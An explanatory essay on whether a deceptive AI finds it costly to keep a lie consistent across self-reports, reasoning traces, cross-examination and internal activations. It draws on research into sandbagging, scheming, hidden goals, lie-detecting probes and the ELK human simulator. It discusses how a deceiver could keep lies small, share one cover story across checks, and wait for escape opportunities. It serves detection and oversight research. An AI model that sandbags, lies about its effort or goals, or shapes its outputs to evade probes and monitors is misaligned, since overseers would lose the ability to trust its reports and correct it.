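# The cost to a deceptive AI of keeping a lie consistent across its answers, its reasoning and its internal states

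## The four places where an AI's lie can be checked

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make statements about themselves, such as what they know, what they are trying to do or whether they followed an instruction. Developers and outside evaluators rely on these statements, some of which may be lies. An overseer who suspects a lie can ask the model about itself, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, question it repeatedly to look for contradictions, or measure the numbers that the network computes internally. To survive all four checks, a lie has to be consistent in all four places at once. Whether these imperfect checks together make a strong one depends on how hard it is for the model to maintain that consistency.

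We use one invented example throughout. A developer gives a model a multiple-choice maths test of forty questions and tells it that a high score will delay its release. The model works out the right answers but submits wrong answers to most of the questions. When the developer asks, it says it did its best. Question 7 asks how many prime numbers lie between 10 and 30, and the model works out the correct answer, six, but submits seven.

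*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it would not be put into use if more than half its answers were correct. The model scored lower than it did without that instruction, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform. Researchers call this sandbagging.

### Lies and their neighbours

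Here, a lie is a false statement that the system making it believes to be false. The traditional philosophical definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement. Belief is already hard to establish in a neural network, and people who build lie detectors for AI tend to leave intention out. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) omits it, as does *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which looks for what it calls knowing falsehoods.

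Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model knows a fact it denies. The conversation may already contain the fact, say because a software tool has just returned it. The model may state the fact as soon as the pressure to deny it is gone. Or the model may have done well in training on material that it could master only by absorbing the fact. The maths case involves two beliefs that are easy to confuse. If the model solves question 7 the next day, with no release at stake, that is evidence that it knew the answer was six. But "I did my best" is a lie only if the model also believes that it did not do its best. Training could conceivably give a model a reflex to fail such tests without the model knowing it, and its claim would then be false but sincere.

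Other failures look like lies from outside. A model that miscounts the primes and says it tried has made an error, but its claim to have tried is true. A model that has no access to how it reached seven, and gives a plausible explanation when the developer asks, is confabulating. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, put invented citations and unfaithful explanations in this category, because training rewarded text that sounded right and nothing shows that the model chose the falsehood to get something. A model might also say "I did my best" after every test, whatever had happened. This indifference to the truth is closer to what philosophers call bullshit, though *AI Deception* (2025) acknowledges that some of it would still count as deception under its functional definition.

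Omission, by contrast, can be entirely deliberate. If nobody asks about effort and the model keeps quiet, it has deceived the developer without lying, since on the traditional definition a lie needs a statement. A true but misleading remark, such as "prime-counting questions are easy to get wrong", also deceives without lying. In both cases, an examiner has no false sentence to contradict. Researchers have also studied both less than fabrication. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test for fabricated content, nine test for omission, and three touch on misleading truths.

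Strategic deception, following Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), means causing or trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. The purpose is the most important part of this definition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) contrasts a poker player, who bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think, with a stick insect, whose body always misleads predators, and an opossum, which plays dead by instinct. To tell the bluffer from the opossum, one changes what the deceiver has reason to believe about its audience and watches whether its behaviour changes. A maths model that keeps failing after the developer has told it that scores no longer affect release looks more like the opossum.

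A hidden goal is an aim that guides a model's behaviour and that the model conceals from its overseers. In the example, the aim is to be released. Apollo Research argues that the goals worth worrying about are those that stay stable across contexts, unlike a task a user has just typed in. A model with a hidden goal need not lie until somebody asks about the goal.

### From activations to an answer

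A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. A series of processing stages then transforms these numbers using the model's weights, which are set during training. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The last stage produces a probability for every token that might come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes billions of computations for every word, in a form that the company's own researchers cannot simply read.

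Reasoning models write at length before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the same weights compute both it and the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why models need the trace for long computations. In the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only forward through the stages, so a result that emerges late in one pass can re-enter at the first stage only as a written token. A sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, which acts as the model's working memory.

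Other researchers have tried to work out the limits of what a model can do without written reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) offers a method for calculating an upper bound on the serial computation a network can perform unseen, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves bounds on what any Transformer can achieve if filler replaces the content of its reasoning trace. A capable model can probably count the primes between 10 and 30 without writing anything down, but it may not be able to work through a long proof that way.

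### The four layers

From here on, "layer" means one of the four places where an overseer can check a lie. It does not refer to the processing stages of a network, which engineers also call layers.

Self-reports are what a model says about its own beliefs, aims or past actions when someone asks. Anyone who can send the model a message can collect them. To keep up the lie in the maths case, the model must say that it tried, and probably also that it is weak at arithmetic and has no stake in the result. An overseer learns very little from a self-report alone, because there is nothing to compare it with. A contradiction appears when the model's behaviour elsewhere doesn't match the report, such as when it solves the same problems outside the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) includes this comparison in its measure of sandbagging. A question counts only if the model answered it correctly in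 a plain condition, answered it wrongly when it was labelled as part of a dangerous-capability test, and an AI judge concluded from the transcript, including the reasoning, that the wrong answer was deliberate.

The next place is the reasoning trace, which developers can read in full but users may not see at all. Korbak and colleagues discuss making traces visible to users but don't recommend for or against it. To keep the lie consistent here, the model has to write working for each question it fails on purpose, and that working has to end in the wrong answer and look like an honest attempt. On question 7, it could list 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 27 and 29 and count seven, without mentioning release anywhere in the trace. If it instead wrote "the answer is six, so I should pick something else", the trace would directly contradict the self-report.

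Real models have produced contradictions this blunt, though researchers had trained them to. Cooney and colleagues built model organisms, which are models given a known flaw to test detection methods on. One acts on a hidden belief that the user is a woman. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning trace that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then answered that it had no information. Another, the Maths Sandbagger, does badly on maths questions in English and normally in any other language. It denies this when asked directly, yet it reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of maths questions from outside its training material.

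A reasoning trace that looks innocent is weaker evidence of honesty than an incriminating trace is of deception. Korbak and colleagues point out that on easy problems a model can do the incriminating reasoning in its activations and write only what looks innocent. A trace can also misdescribe the computation even when the model isn't being deceptive. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives an example in which Claude starts from the number that a calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead to it.

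Cross-examination is questioning that looks for contradictions among a model's answers, in one conversation or across separate ones. It takes more questions than a self-report but no more access. Suppose the developer asks how the model got seven, and it replies that it took 27 for a prime. The developer can then check whether it divided by 27 correctly in question 12, and whether it accepts 27 as prime in a fresh conversation where a teacher asks it to mark a pupil's list. To keep the lie consistent, the model has to show the same invented weakness in arithmetic wherever an examiner might look, even across conversations that share no memory.

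A model's wrong answers can also reveal that it is lying. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a principle from clinical tests for feigned memory loss. Someone who does not know the answers will score at about chance, so scoring far below chance requires knowledge of them. With four options per question, guessing on the maths test would average ten correct answers out of forty, and would produce two or fewer only about once in a thousand attempts. A careful liar would therefore aim for ten or more. The test might also miss less careful models, because the small models in the study, when told to underperform, favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

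Fewer people can check a model's activations than any of the other three places, because recording them requires running the model's weights. Only the developer can do that, unless the weights are published, in which case anyone with the hardware can. Researchers usually check activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property such as honesty. For the maths lie to go undetected, the probe has to classify the activations behind "I did my best" as it would those of a model that did its best. But if the model reliably avoids right answers, it has to compute them, and if it tailors its later replies to what it did, it has to represent that too.

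Unlike in the other layers, a contradiction here is a score above a threshold that researchers set using honest statements, not a conflict between two sentences. The score can separate cases whose text looks identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two model organisms that deny the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully, and removed the reasoning traces. One of the probes they trained flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

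The same team did much worse on a version of the Maths Sandbagger, scoring 63% on a scale where 50% is chance. They suggest that the model may not believe it sandbags when it denies doing so. As evidence, they report that the score rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. If they are right, the probe scored low because there was no lie to detect.

In practice these checks overlap. One detector that Cooney and colleagues tested takes an internal measurement during a self-report. It asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then reads the activations at the word "yes" or "no".

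### What consistency might cost

The consistency burden is how much more work it takes to keep a lie free of contradictions than to tell the truth. An honest model that had failed the maths test would also have to explain question 7 and answer the follow-up questions, so the burden includes only the work beyond that.

That excess could take several forms, most of which appear in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a book-length report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A deceptive model could need extra computation to work out excuses and check them against earlier answers, which an honest model can skip. It could also need extra capacity, since the machinery for deceiving has to be stored in the weights. Its work could suffer because some of its effort goes into the cover story, and training may penalise the worse results. (In the maths case the model lies in order to lose marks, so worse results on some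 other task would be a better measure of the lie's burden.) The model also risks exposure, even when the other burdens are small. It can sometimes reduce one burden by increasing another. For example, storing a cover story in advance saves reasoning during questioning but takes up room in the weights.

There are two views of how hard it is for an AI to keep a lie consistent. On the first, a truthful system can stay consistent by reporting the facts, while a lying one must construct that consistency itself everywhere the lie can be checked, so each added check makes all the others harder to pass. On the second, a capable model with one hidden goal needs only one policy, roughly "behave as a model that had tried and failed would behave", and what it says, writes and computes follows from that with little extra effort.

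The disagreement is about whether layers are complementary in cost: whether deceiving two of them together costs more than the sum of deceiving each alone. Write $C(t)$ for the burden of deceiving someone who reads only the trace, $C(a)$ for that of deceiving a probe on the activations, and $C(t,a)$ for that of deceiving both at once. The layers are complementary in cost if

$$C(t,a) > C(t) + C(a).$$

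If a single policy handles both, $C(t,a)$ is less than the sum and may be as low as the larger of the two terms. The comparison makes sense only when everything is measured in the same unit, because there is no obvious way to convert tokens of reasoning into points lost on a task.

Layers are complementary in detection when each catches lies that the other misses. Suppose a trace reader and a probe each catch 60 out of 100 lies, and 36 of those lies are caught by both. Together they catch 84, which is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't show that the lies took more effort to keep up.

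The two senses are easiest to confuse when the cost is risk of exposure. In the example, each check carries a 60% risk and the pair carries 84%, which is less than their sum of 120%. The chance that at least one of two checks succeeds can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. Risk of exposure therefore shows complementarity in cost only if deceiving one layer makes the liar easier to catch in the other, for example if keeping its trace clean led a model to produce activations that a probe flagged more often.

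## Why a lie should cost more than the truth

The view that deception takes an AI more work than honesty starts from the old observation that one lie tends to require another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, develops this observation in two 2008 essays on the website Read the Sequences. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, he imagines handing a geologist a pebble and claiming it came from a particular beach. The geologist might see at once that this is false, because the rock is the wrong kind or isn't worn enough. Yudkowsky doesn't know which features would reveal the lie, so he can't prepare for them.

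The same essay includes a dialogue in which someone explains an absence by inventing a business trip. Asked what the trip was about, he says it was a confidential negotiation with a major client. The questioner then wants to call the liar's boss to thank him, so the liar has to tell a third lie, that the boss is out of the office. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky argues that lies also spread from particular facts to general rules. People who deny that humans evolved can lie about the details of human anatomy, or about how evolution works and then about what counts as evidence in science.

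In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes lying as taking more effort than telling the truth. An innocent person can answer questions about the night of a murder by remembering it, while the murderer has to invent an account and check that it is consistent. Carlsmith has noticed something similar when playing Werewolf, a party game in which a few players have secret roles. The villagers can simply reason about who is guilty, but a werewolf has to work out what a villager would be thinking while also pursuing its own aims.

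The argument has five steps:

1. Facts are connected, so a false claim about one of them conflicts with others.
2. A truthful speaker can take further details from the world or from memory, and those details already agree with one another.
3. A liar has to invent the connected details and keep them compatible.
4. Inventing and checking details takes resources that a truthful speaker doesn't need.
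5. Each additional check demands more details, so the burden grows with the number of checks.

If all five are true, deceiving two layers costs more than deceiving one, but that alone doesn't make the layers complementary in cost. A toy calculation shows what else is needed. Suppose the liar must compare every invented detail with every other, that the reasoning trace requires $m$ details, and that cross-examination requires $n$ different ones. The number of comparisons is then

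$$\frac{(m+n)(m+n-1)}{2} = \frac{m(m-1)}{2} + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} + mn.$$

The first two terms on the right are the comparisons needed to deceive each layer separately, and $mn$ is the number of extra comparisons needed to deceive both. With five details in each layer, the liar needs 10 comparisons for the trace, 10 for the questioning and 25 more to make the two agree. On these assumptions, the layers are complementary, meaning that deceiving both takes more comparisons than the sum of deceiving each alone. But if the same details can serve both layers, the total may fall below that sum, and a liar that generates all its details from one coherent story may not need to compare them at all.

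This calculation doesn't apply to a probe, because the AI doesn't have to give it any details. If adding a probe makes a lie harder to maintain, it must be for another reason. For example, the AI may have to use the truth to choose a wrong answer without leaving a pattern that the probe can detect.

### How small a lie can be

The claim that a liar must invent connected details is the step most open to objection. A liar can change only a point or two that nobody is likely to check, and rely on the facts for everything else, as an honest speaker would. On question 7 of the maths test, the model could list the six primes correctly and then write that there are seven, without having to claim that 27 is prime. Even a model that is good at arithmetic can miscount, so the error implies nothing about question 12 and leaves the examiner very little to follow up.

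Yudkowsky accepts that many connections between facts are too weak to be useful. A penny on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, but nobody could study the Moon and work out whether the penny landed heads or tails. He also says that not all lies spin out of control. In *Dark Side Epistemology* he imagines passing off a driveway pebble as one from a beach, and he reports that a geologist corrected him in the comments. Most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so the lie would have worked even on a geologist, although a pebble from a mountain would have looked wrong.

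The correction shows that a small lie can succeed, but that the liar may not know whether it will. To choose a safe lie deliberately, the liar has to know which connections the overseer can check. A model trained on a lot of text about geology, or about how developers test AI systems, may be able to identify more of these connections than most human liars could. The overseer still has the advantage of choosing its questions after hearing the lie.

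A small lie is easier to keep consistent, but it may not be enough to achieve the liar's purpose. A single miscount would barely change the model's score, and the model is trying to fail most of the forty questions. If it normally gets one question in twenty wrong, the developer would expect about two errors, so more than twenty can't pass as separate slips. The model then has to claim a general weakness in arithmetic, which affects its answers to other questions and in other conversations.

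A deceptive model can also avoid inventing details by leaving them out. When the developer asks how it arrived at seven, it can say that it isn't sure. Yudkowsky grants that silence carries less risk than lying. The developer could insist on an explanation and treat vagueness as suspicious, but this works only if honest models usually give clear answers. Honest models often have no access to how they arrived at a result, so they might be just as vague. The developer would need to know how honest models respond to the same question before drawing any conclusion.

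The same lack of access weakens the claim that a truthful speaker can rely on memory. In a fresh conversation, neither an honest model nor a deceptive one has a record of the test. The claim holds up better for facts the model can work out again. Any copy of an honest model can work out that 27 is 3 times 9. A copy that has to maintain that 27 is prime can't get this from arithmetic, so it needs either the false claim stored in its weights or a plan that leads it to invent the same claim each time. A lie about arithmetic is therefore harder to keep consistent across separate conversations than a lie about how hard the model tried last week.

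Lies about goals may be the easiest to keep consistent. "I have no stake in whether you release me" doesn't contradict any theorem or log file, only the model's internal states and whatever the goal makes it do. But a hidden goal guides behaviour by definition, and every action it changes is another fact the AI has to reconcile with its denial. Carlsmith compares two spies in the Manhattan Project. A spy who only pretends to be loyal can act exactly like a loyal employee, but one who sabotages the work also has to hide the sabotage. Similarly, an AI can keep up the lie easily if it hides its goal and waits for an opportunity. The drawback for the AI is that, while it waits, it may do good work for its developers, including work that helps them control AI systems like itself.

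### Whether lying takes more computation

Research suggests that people respond more slowly when they lie. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, looked for an equivalent in AI by counting the tokens in reasoning traces. They gave three models 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. In separate runs, they told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who answers without regard for whether the answer is true.

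Lying took more reasoning than telling the truth in all three models. The liar's reasoning traces were about 11% longer in Google's Gemma-4-e4b, twice as long in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and three times as long in Qwen-3.5-9b. The Gemma figure probably understates the difference because it covers only answers that came with a trace, and Gemma skipped its reasoning on 28% of prompts when it played the truth-teller but on only 6% when it played the liar.

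These models had nothing to keep consistent, however, because each answer was a single letter and the researchers reset the model's memory after every question. A bullshitter doesn't care about the truth, so the role doesn't require a model to suppress it or protect a false story. Yet the role took about as many tokens as lying in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29% more in Qwen. The extra reasoning may therefore come from playing an unusual role, or from having to choose among three wrong options instead of giving the one right answer. The comparison isn't clean, because the models interpreted the role differently. As bullshitters, Gemma answered 12% of questions correctly, Qwen 41% and GPT-OSS 76%, where random choice would give 25%. The experiment supports the claim that these prompted lies take more computation, but it doesn't show that the extra computation goes into consistency.

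A different possibility is that deception is less stable than honesty. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise. When the models had to choose immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and they tended to favour it more after reasoning. The researchers then reworded the dilemmas, sampled new answers to the original versions, and added random noise to the models' activations. All three changes turned deceptive choices into honest ones much more often than the reverse.

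They also interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and made the model choose at that point. Runs of deceptive choices were shorter than runs of honest ones, even when the model ended up recommending deception. If the same were true of lies that a model tells on its own behalf, long questioning would make a lie harder to keep up, because every further sentence would be another chance to slip back into honesty.

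That condition is far from certain, because the models in this study were recommending deception in a story and had no false claim to defend. The instability may also simply reflect how rare deceptive answers are. If a model answers honestly four times out of five, a deceptive answer is likely to change when the model is sampled again, as any unusual answer would be. Yuan and colleagues instead propose that deceptive answers occupy narrower regions of activation space. They report measurements that support this, but leave open whether training made those regions narrow. In a model trained to deny a secret, the denial might be more stable than the truth.

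### Whether training would notice the cost

Carlsmith asks whether the extra reasoning that deception requires would stop training from producing deceptive models. He focuses on what he calls schemers, AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He identifies several kinds of reasoning that a schemer needs and an honest model doesn't. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to keep checking whether it can safely escape or take over, without falling for its developers' traps. If it also undermines its developers in the meantime, for example by sandbagging, it needs excuses and cover stories.

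Only the work a schemer does on its cover stories is part of the consistency burden. Carlsmith expects undermining to add substantially to a schemer's work, but a schemer can choose not to do it. Others expect even the full workload of scheming to be small for a capable enough model.

To get a sense of scale, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 processing stages that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the model takes ten steps to decide to do well in training, and starts on its task only afterwards, the decision uses 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. Carlsmith mentions that GPT-4 reportedly has about 120 stages. At the same ten steps per stage, the decision would use about 0.8%.

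He compares this cost with a possible advantage of scheming. Many different goals could motivate a model to scheme, so training might produce a very simple one, which could take up fewer parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). *Scheming AIs* estimates the most that this could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model.

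The true saving is probably much smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty in order to fake it. It saves only the parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts (about a quadrillion), 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. Carlsmith allows one parameter per bit, which gives a saving of at most 50 parameters.

Even on the larger estimate, the share of computation a schemer loses is a thousand times the share of parameters it saves. This is suggestive at best, because nobody has established how much computation a parameter is worth in training. Carlsmith describes the result as "only a very initial and hazy calculation" and invites others to improve on it. The calculation assumes that the model can't work on its task while it is deciding to scheme, and that it has to decide again for every input. A model with some form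 of memory could decide once and store the conclusion. None of the ten steps go towards keeping a lie consistent, so the calculation is very weak evidence about how much computation a cover story takes. It might take a lot for a saboteur and almost none for a schemer that waits.

Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning probably hurts a schemer more than a simpler goal helps it, but that both effects could be too small to stand out from the noise. Much depends on what he calls slack, which is how much room training leaves for models that earn less than the maximum reward. He compares training with little slack to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and training with a lot of slack to a firm where people drink martinis at lunch and only sometimes have to make money. A loss of 0.1% could be decisive when there is little slack, but when there is a lot, it would probably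 matter less than how much room for written reasoning the developers happened to give the model, or when they stopped training it.

Carlsmith thinks developers could reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. They could also make deception more demanding by putting models under time pressure, restricting their computation, making them plan in readable text, or setting traps that take more thought to recognise. But some of these measures would limit honest models too, and Carlsmith acknowledges that they begin to resemble using less capable systems.

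His calculation concerns a network that processes each input in a single pass. Reasoning models have much more room, since their traces can run to thousands of tokens. A later essay, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, quotes the calculation and guesses that such costs don't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It proposes taking a model that already writes a short passage of scheming at the start of each trace, and giving it about as much reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, as R1-Zero had. The essay gives a 75% chance that the passage would remain, even with a mild penalty on long traces. A passage of 50 tokens, for example, would lengthen a trace of 5,000 by 1%, which is ten times the share in Carlsmith's example.

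This is a forecast about an experiment, not a result. If it is right, the cost of scheming can't be what keeps present models from doing it. The essay gives other reasons. One is that these models learned to reason largely from human text, most of which is benign. Partly for this reason, its author lowers the estimated chance of scheming in the first AIs that could greatly speed up safety research from about 25% to about 15%.

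A commenter who had studied OpenAI's models disputed part of this account, describing a model that tried at great length, in many settings, to guess how it would be graded. The model's awareness of its situation had increased sharply during reinforcement learning. This suggests that training won't remove reasoning about the overseer merely because it takes up space. But guessing the grading scheme may have earned the model higher rewards, so the example doesn't show that reasoning with no benefit would also survive.

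### Fewer liars or easier detection

The cost of lying could protect overseers in two ways. If it lowers a model's reward during training, training will tend to change the weights until the model stops lying, so fewer models will be deceptive. Carlsmith tried to estimate this effect, which depends on training being strict enough to respond to small losses. The cost could also make deceptive models easier to catch without changing how many there are. In Yudkowsky's example, a liar can say without effort that a pebble came from a beach, and the only cost is the risk that a geologist will know better, which doesn't depend on how strict the liar's training was.

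The cost of a lie could be too small to affect training but large enough for an overseer to notice. OpenAI, for example, hides its models' raw reasoning from developers but reports how many tokens the reasoning took. Morales and colleagues suggest that such counts could help reveal untruthful answers. So far they have found differences between averages over many questions, but have not shown that a count can identify an individual lie.

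Developers can penalise the lies they catch during training, so that a lie that risks exposure also risks lowering the model's reward. But training can also reward a model for being hard to catch. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes a worrying kind of training in which the AI has to guess what its developers hope to find, then produce supporting evidence that contains no contradictions. A model trained that way would be rewarded for keeping a false story consistent, so the effort this takes would no longer be a disadvantage.

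## How a single hidden goal could make consistency cheap

According to the opposing view, a deceptive model can follow one rule instead of inventing and storing many separate lies. The rule is to respond as an honest, aligned model would, where "aligned" means having the goals its developers intended. The model needs no record of earlier answers, because any copy of it can apply the same rule in a fresh conversation and arrive at a compatible answer. Each further check only requires the model to apply the rule again.

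The rule is easiest to follow for a model whose only secret is its goal. Such a model can solve the maths test properly, show its real working and explain its answers truthfully, because an aligned model would do the same. It has to lie only when someone asks what it wants, or when a true answer would reveal its goal. Nearly all of its answers can therefore be consistent for the same reason a truthful speaker's are, which is that they describe the same world.

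The rule helps less when the model fails the test on purpose, because there are many ways to try and fail. Its copies may pretend to have different weaknesses in different conversations unless the model stores one particular weakness in advance, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

One rule can cover all four layers with little effort only if the hidden goal is active wherever an overseer might look. The model must also be able to predict an honest model's answers, written reasoning and internal computations in enough detail, and to make each of its own layers match.

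### The human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center work out an example of such a rule in detail. They imagine the SmartVault, a building in which an AI controls the equipment that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what a plan would lead to and predicts what the security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions by drawing on the predictor's internal calculations. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the video, and the developers want the reporter to tell them about it.

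People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two disagree only when the video would fool the person. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

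The human simulator uses a single procedure to produce false answers to any number of questions, and each answer fits what the overseer already expects. It has no stored lies and no motive to deceive, so it isn't a schemer.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for the computation they use, which would discourage simulating a person's reasoning if that took more computation than translating what the predictor knows. But simulation may take less, because the computation it needs depends on how complicated the person's picture of the world is, while translation depends on how complicated the predictor's picture is. If the predictor represents the building as ten trillion tiny facts, finding the diamond among them could take more computation than working out what a guard would think. The predictor may also already contain a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter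 could reuse.

So honesty doesn't automatically take less computation than deception. It could still take less in practice, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. The paper leaves open whether someone could design training questions hard enough to give the direct translator a decisive advantage.

### Looking for contradictions in the simulator's answers

Christiano and colleagues then consider comparing the reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose two nearly identical plans both involve tampering, but the camera shows it in only one. A human simulator would report the visible tampering and deny the hidden tampering, and a person who saw both answers might become suspicious.

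They also give a subtler example. Suppose some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which helps to corrupt the camera. A person can see this happening but doesn't know what it does. For such plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. The person assigns a 1% chance to each, and so regards them as equally good explanations of a video in which the diamond looks safe.

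Over many such plans, the human simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time, a successful defence about 25% of the time, and almost never both. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports both about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events with rates of 49% and 1%. An overseer could penalise the human simulator's suspicious pattern without knowing how the camera works.

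However, training against such patterns might produce a reporter that avoids them by playing what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". This reporter would start with the human simulator's answers, search for facts that would appear suspiciously linked, and adjust its answers to remove the link. To adjust them in the right direction, it would need information about where the person's expectations are wrong. It could get this by running the predictor on many inputs, but that would take a lot of computation.

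The reporter could save computation by using a model of intermediate size. In the paper's illustration, this model is twice as large as the person's picture of the world, and the predictor is a trillion times as large. The reporter could consult the intermediate model many times and still use only a small fraction of the computation that honest translation needs. But the intermediate model would miss errors that only the full predictor can reveal, so an overseer who ran the predictor often enough might still find a pattern that the reporter had failed to remove.

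The authors also suspect, more generally, that some consistent false story always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. They admit that this argument is "very far from watertight" and that some check might give honesty a large advantage. Their method also rejects any proposal that fails in even one plausible case. They show that consistency checks can't guarantee honesty, but such checks could still work well against most models.

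They are similarly dissatisfied with adding more cameras that watch one another, which resembles checking a lie in several layers. This might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they think it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways around them. Yet if they had to use a powerful AI at short notice, they would combine imperfect checks by training a variety of reporters, applying the strongest consistency checks they could find, and treating a plan as a problem if any reporter mentioned tampering. This approach relies on some checks catching what others miss, not on the checks together making a lie harder to keep consistent.

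### Waiting and sabotage

Carlsmith describes a more general argument that deception could take little effort, which he calls the "scheming is easy" story. In this story, a capable model only has to notice that it will achieve more of its goals later if its developers don't change it now, and that doing well in training prevents such changes. It can easily tell whether an opportunity to escape is real or a trap. Supervision is weak enough for the model to get away with sabotage, and the model can hold back when supervision is stronger.

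Carlsmith finds parts of the story hard to believe for models only somewhat better than humans. Deciding to scheme may be easy, but recognising a safe opportunity could take a lot of checking. He compares the model to someone considering a theft or a coup in a surveillance state, where the police control much of what people know and keep trying to trick them into crimes. He suspects that people who expect scheming to take little effort are imagining a deceiver far more capable than its overseers, like an adult playing Werewolf with children. Apollo Research similarly argues that deceiving designers who use targeted countermeasures takes stronger capabilities, because the AI has to satisfy its training and fool the designers' tests at the same time. On both accounts, the effort required depends on how the model's abilities compare with the overseer's.

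How much effort a single hidden goal saves also depends on what the model does while it waits. An AI that merely hides its goal, like the spy in Carlsmith's comparison who only pretends to be loyal, has no sabotage to cover up, and if it succeeds in escaping, it never has to justify itself to a supervisor. An AI that sabotages its work has to avoid being caught for each act while its developers can still investigate it. It also earns less reward in training, because the work it spoils scores worse. The model that fails the maths test is sabotaging its work, so the rule "respond as an honest model would" saves it less effort than it would save a model that only waits.

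Even a model that waits has to keep looking for an opportunity to escape, which an aligned model has no reason to do. This search could leave signs in the waiting model's reasoning trace or activations even if it answers every factual question truthfully.

### How much one story saves

A simple cost model shows what a shared cover story can save and what it can't. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the story costs $F$ to create, and fitting it to layer $i$ costs a further $m_i$. Deceiving $n$ layers with one story costs

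$$C_{\text{one}} = F + \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i,$$

while a separate story for each layer would cost

$$C_{\text{separate}} = nF + \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i.$$

With $F = 10$ and every $m_i = 1$, covering four layers costs 14 with one story and 44 with four separate stories. The saving is $(n-1)F$, here 30, and it grows with every layer the overseer adds. This is the strongest form of the opposing view, since each extra check adds only one unit to the deceiver's cost.

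Suppose that activations are much harder to shape than text, and that making them fit the story takes 100 units of effort. The total rises to $10 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 100 = 113$. The shared story still saves 30, but it doesn't reduce the 100. A hidden goal can give a model a reason to deceive at every layer without giving it control of every layer, just as a person with a strong motive for hiding embarrassment and a perfect excuse ready may still blush. If the model can't shape its activations at all, no amount of effort will make them fit the story.

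A layer that is costly to falsify doesn't make the other checks any stronger, however. In this example, deceiving someone who reads only the trace costs 11, deceiving someone who uses only the probe costs 110, and deceiving someone who uses both costs 111. Adding the trace to the probe therefore raises the cost by only 1. The combined cost is less than 121, the sum of the separate costs, so the layers are not complementary in cost.

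For the layers to be complementary, the model must include extra effort that arises only when an overseer checks two of them together. Let $k$ be the effort of making the trace and the activations agree. Deceiving both then takes $F + m_t + m_a + k$, which exceeds the sum of the efforts for deceiving each separately only if $k > F$. Four layers form six pairs, and if each pair adds the same $k$, the total exceeds the sum of the separate efforts when $6k > 3F$, or $k > F/2$. With $F = 10$, each pair would have to add more than five units. If a single rule makes the deceiver's layers agree automatically, $k$ is zero.

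### Whether one goal is active everywhere

The cost model assumes that the same goal drives everything the AI does. In 2023, Apollo Research thought that language models' goals were often inconsistent and depended strongly on context, but it expected models to become more coherent.

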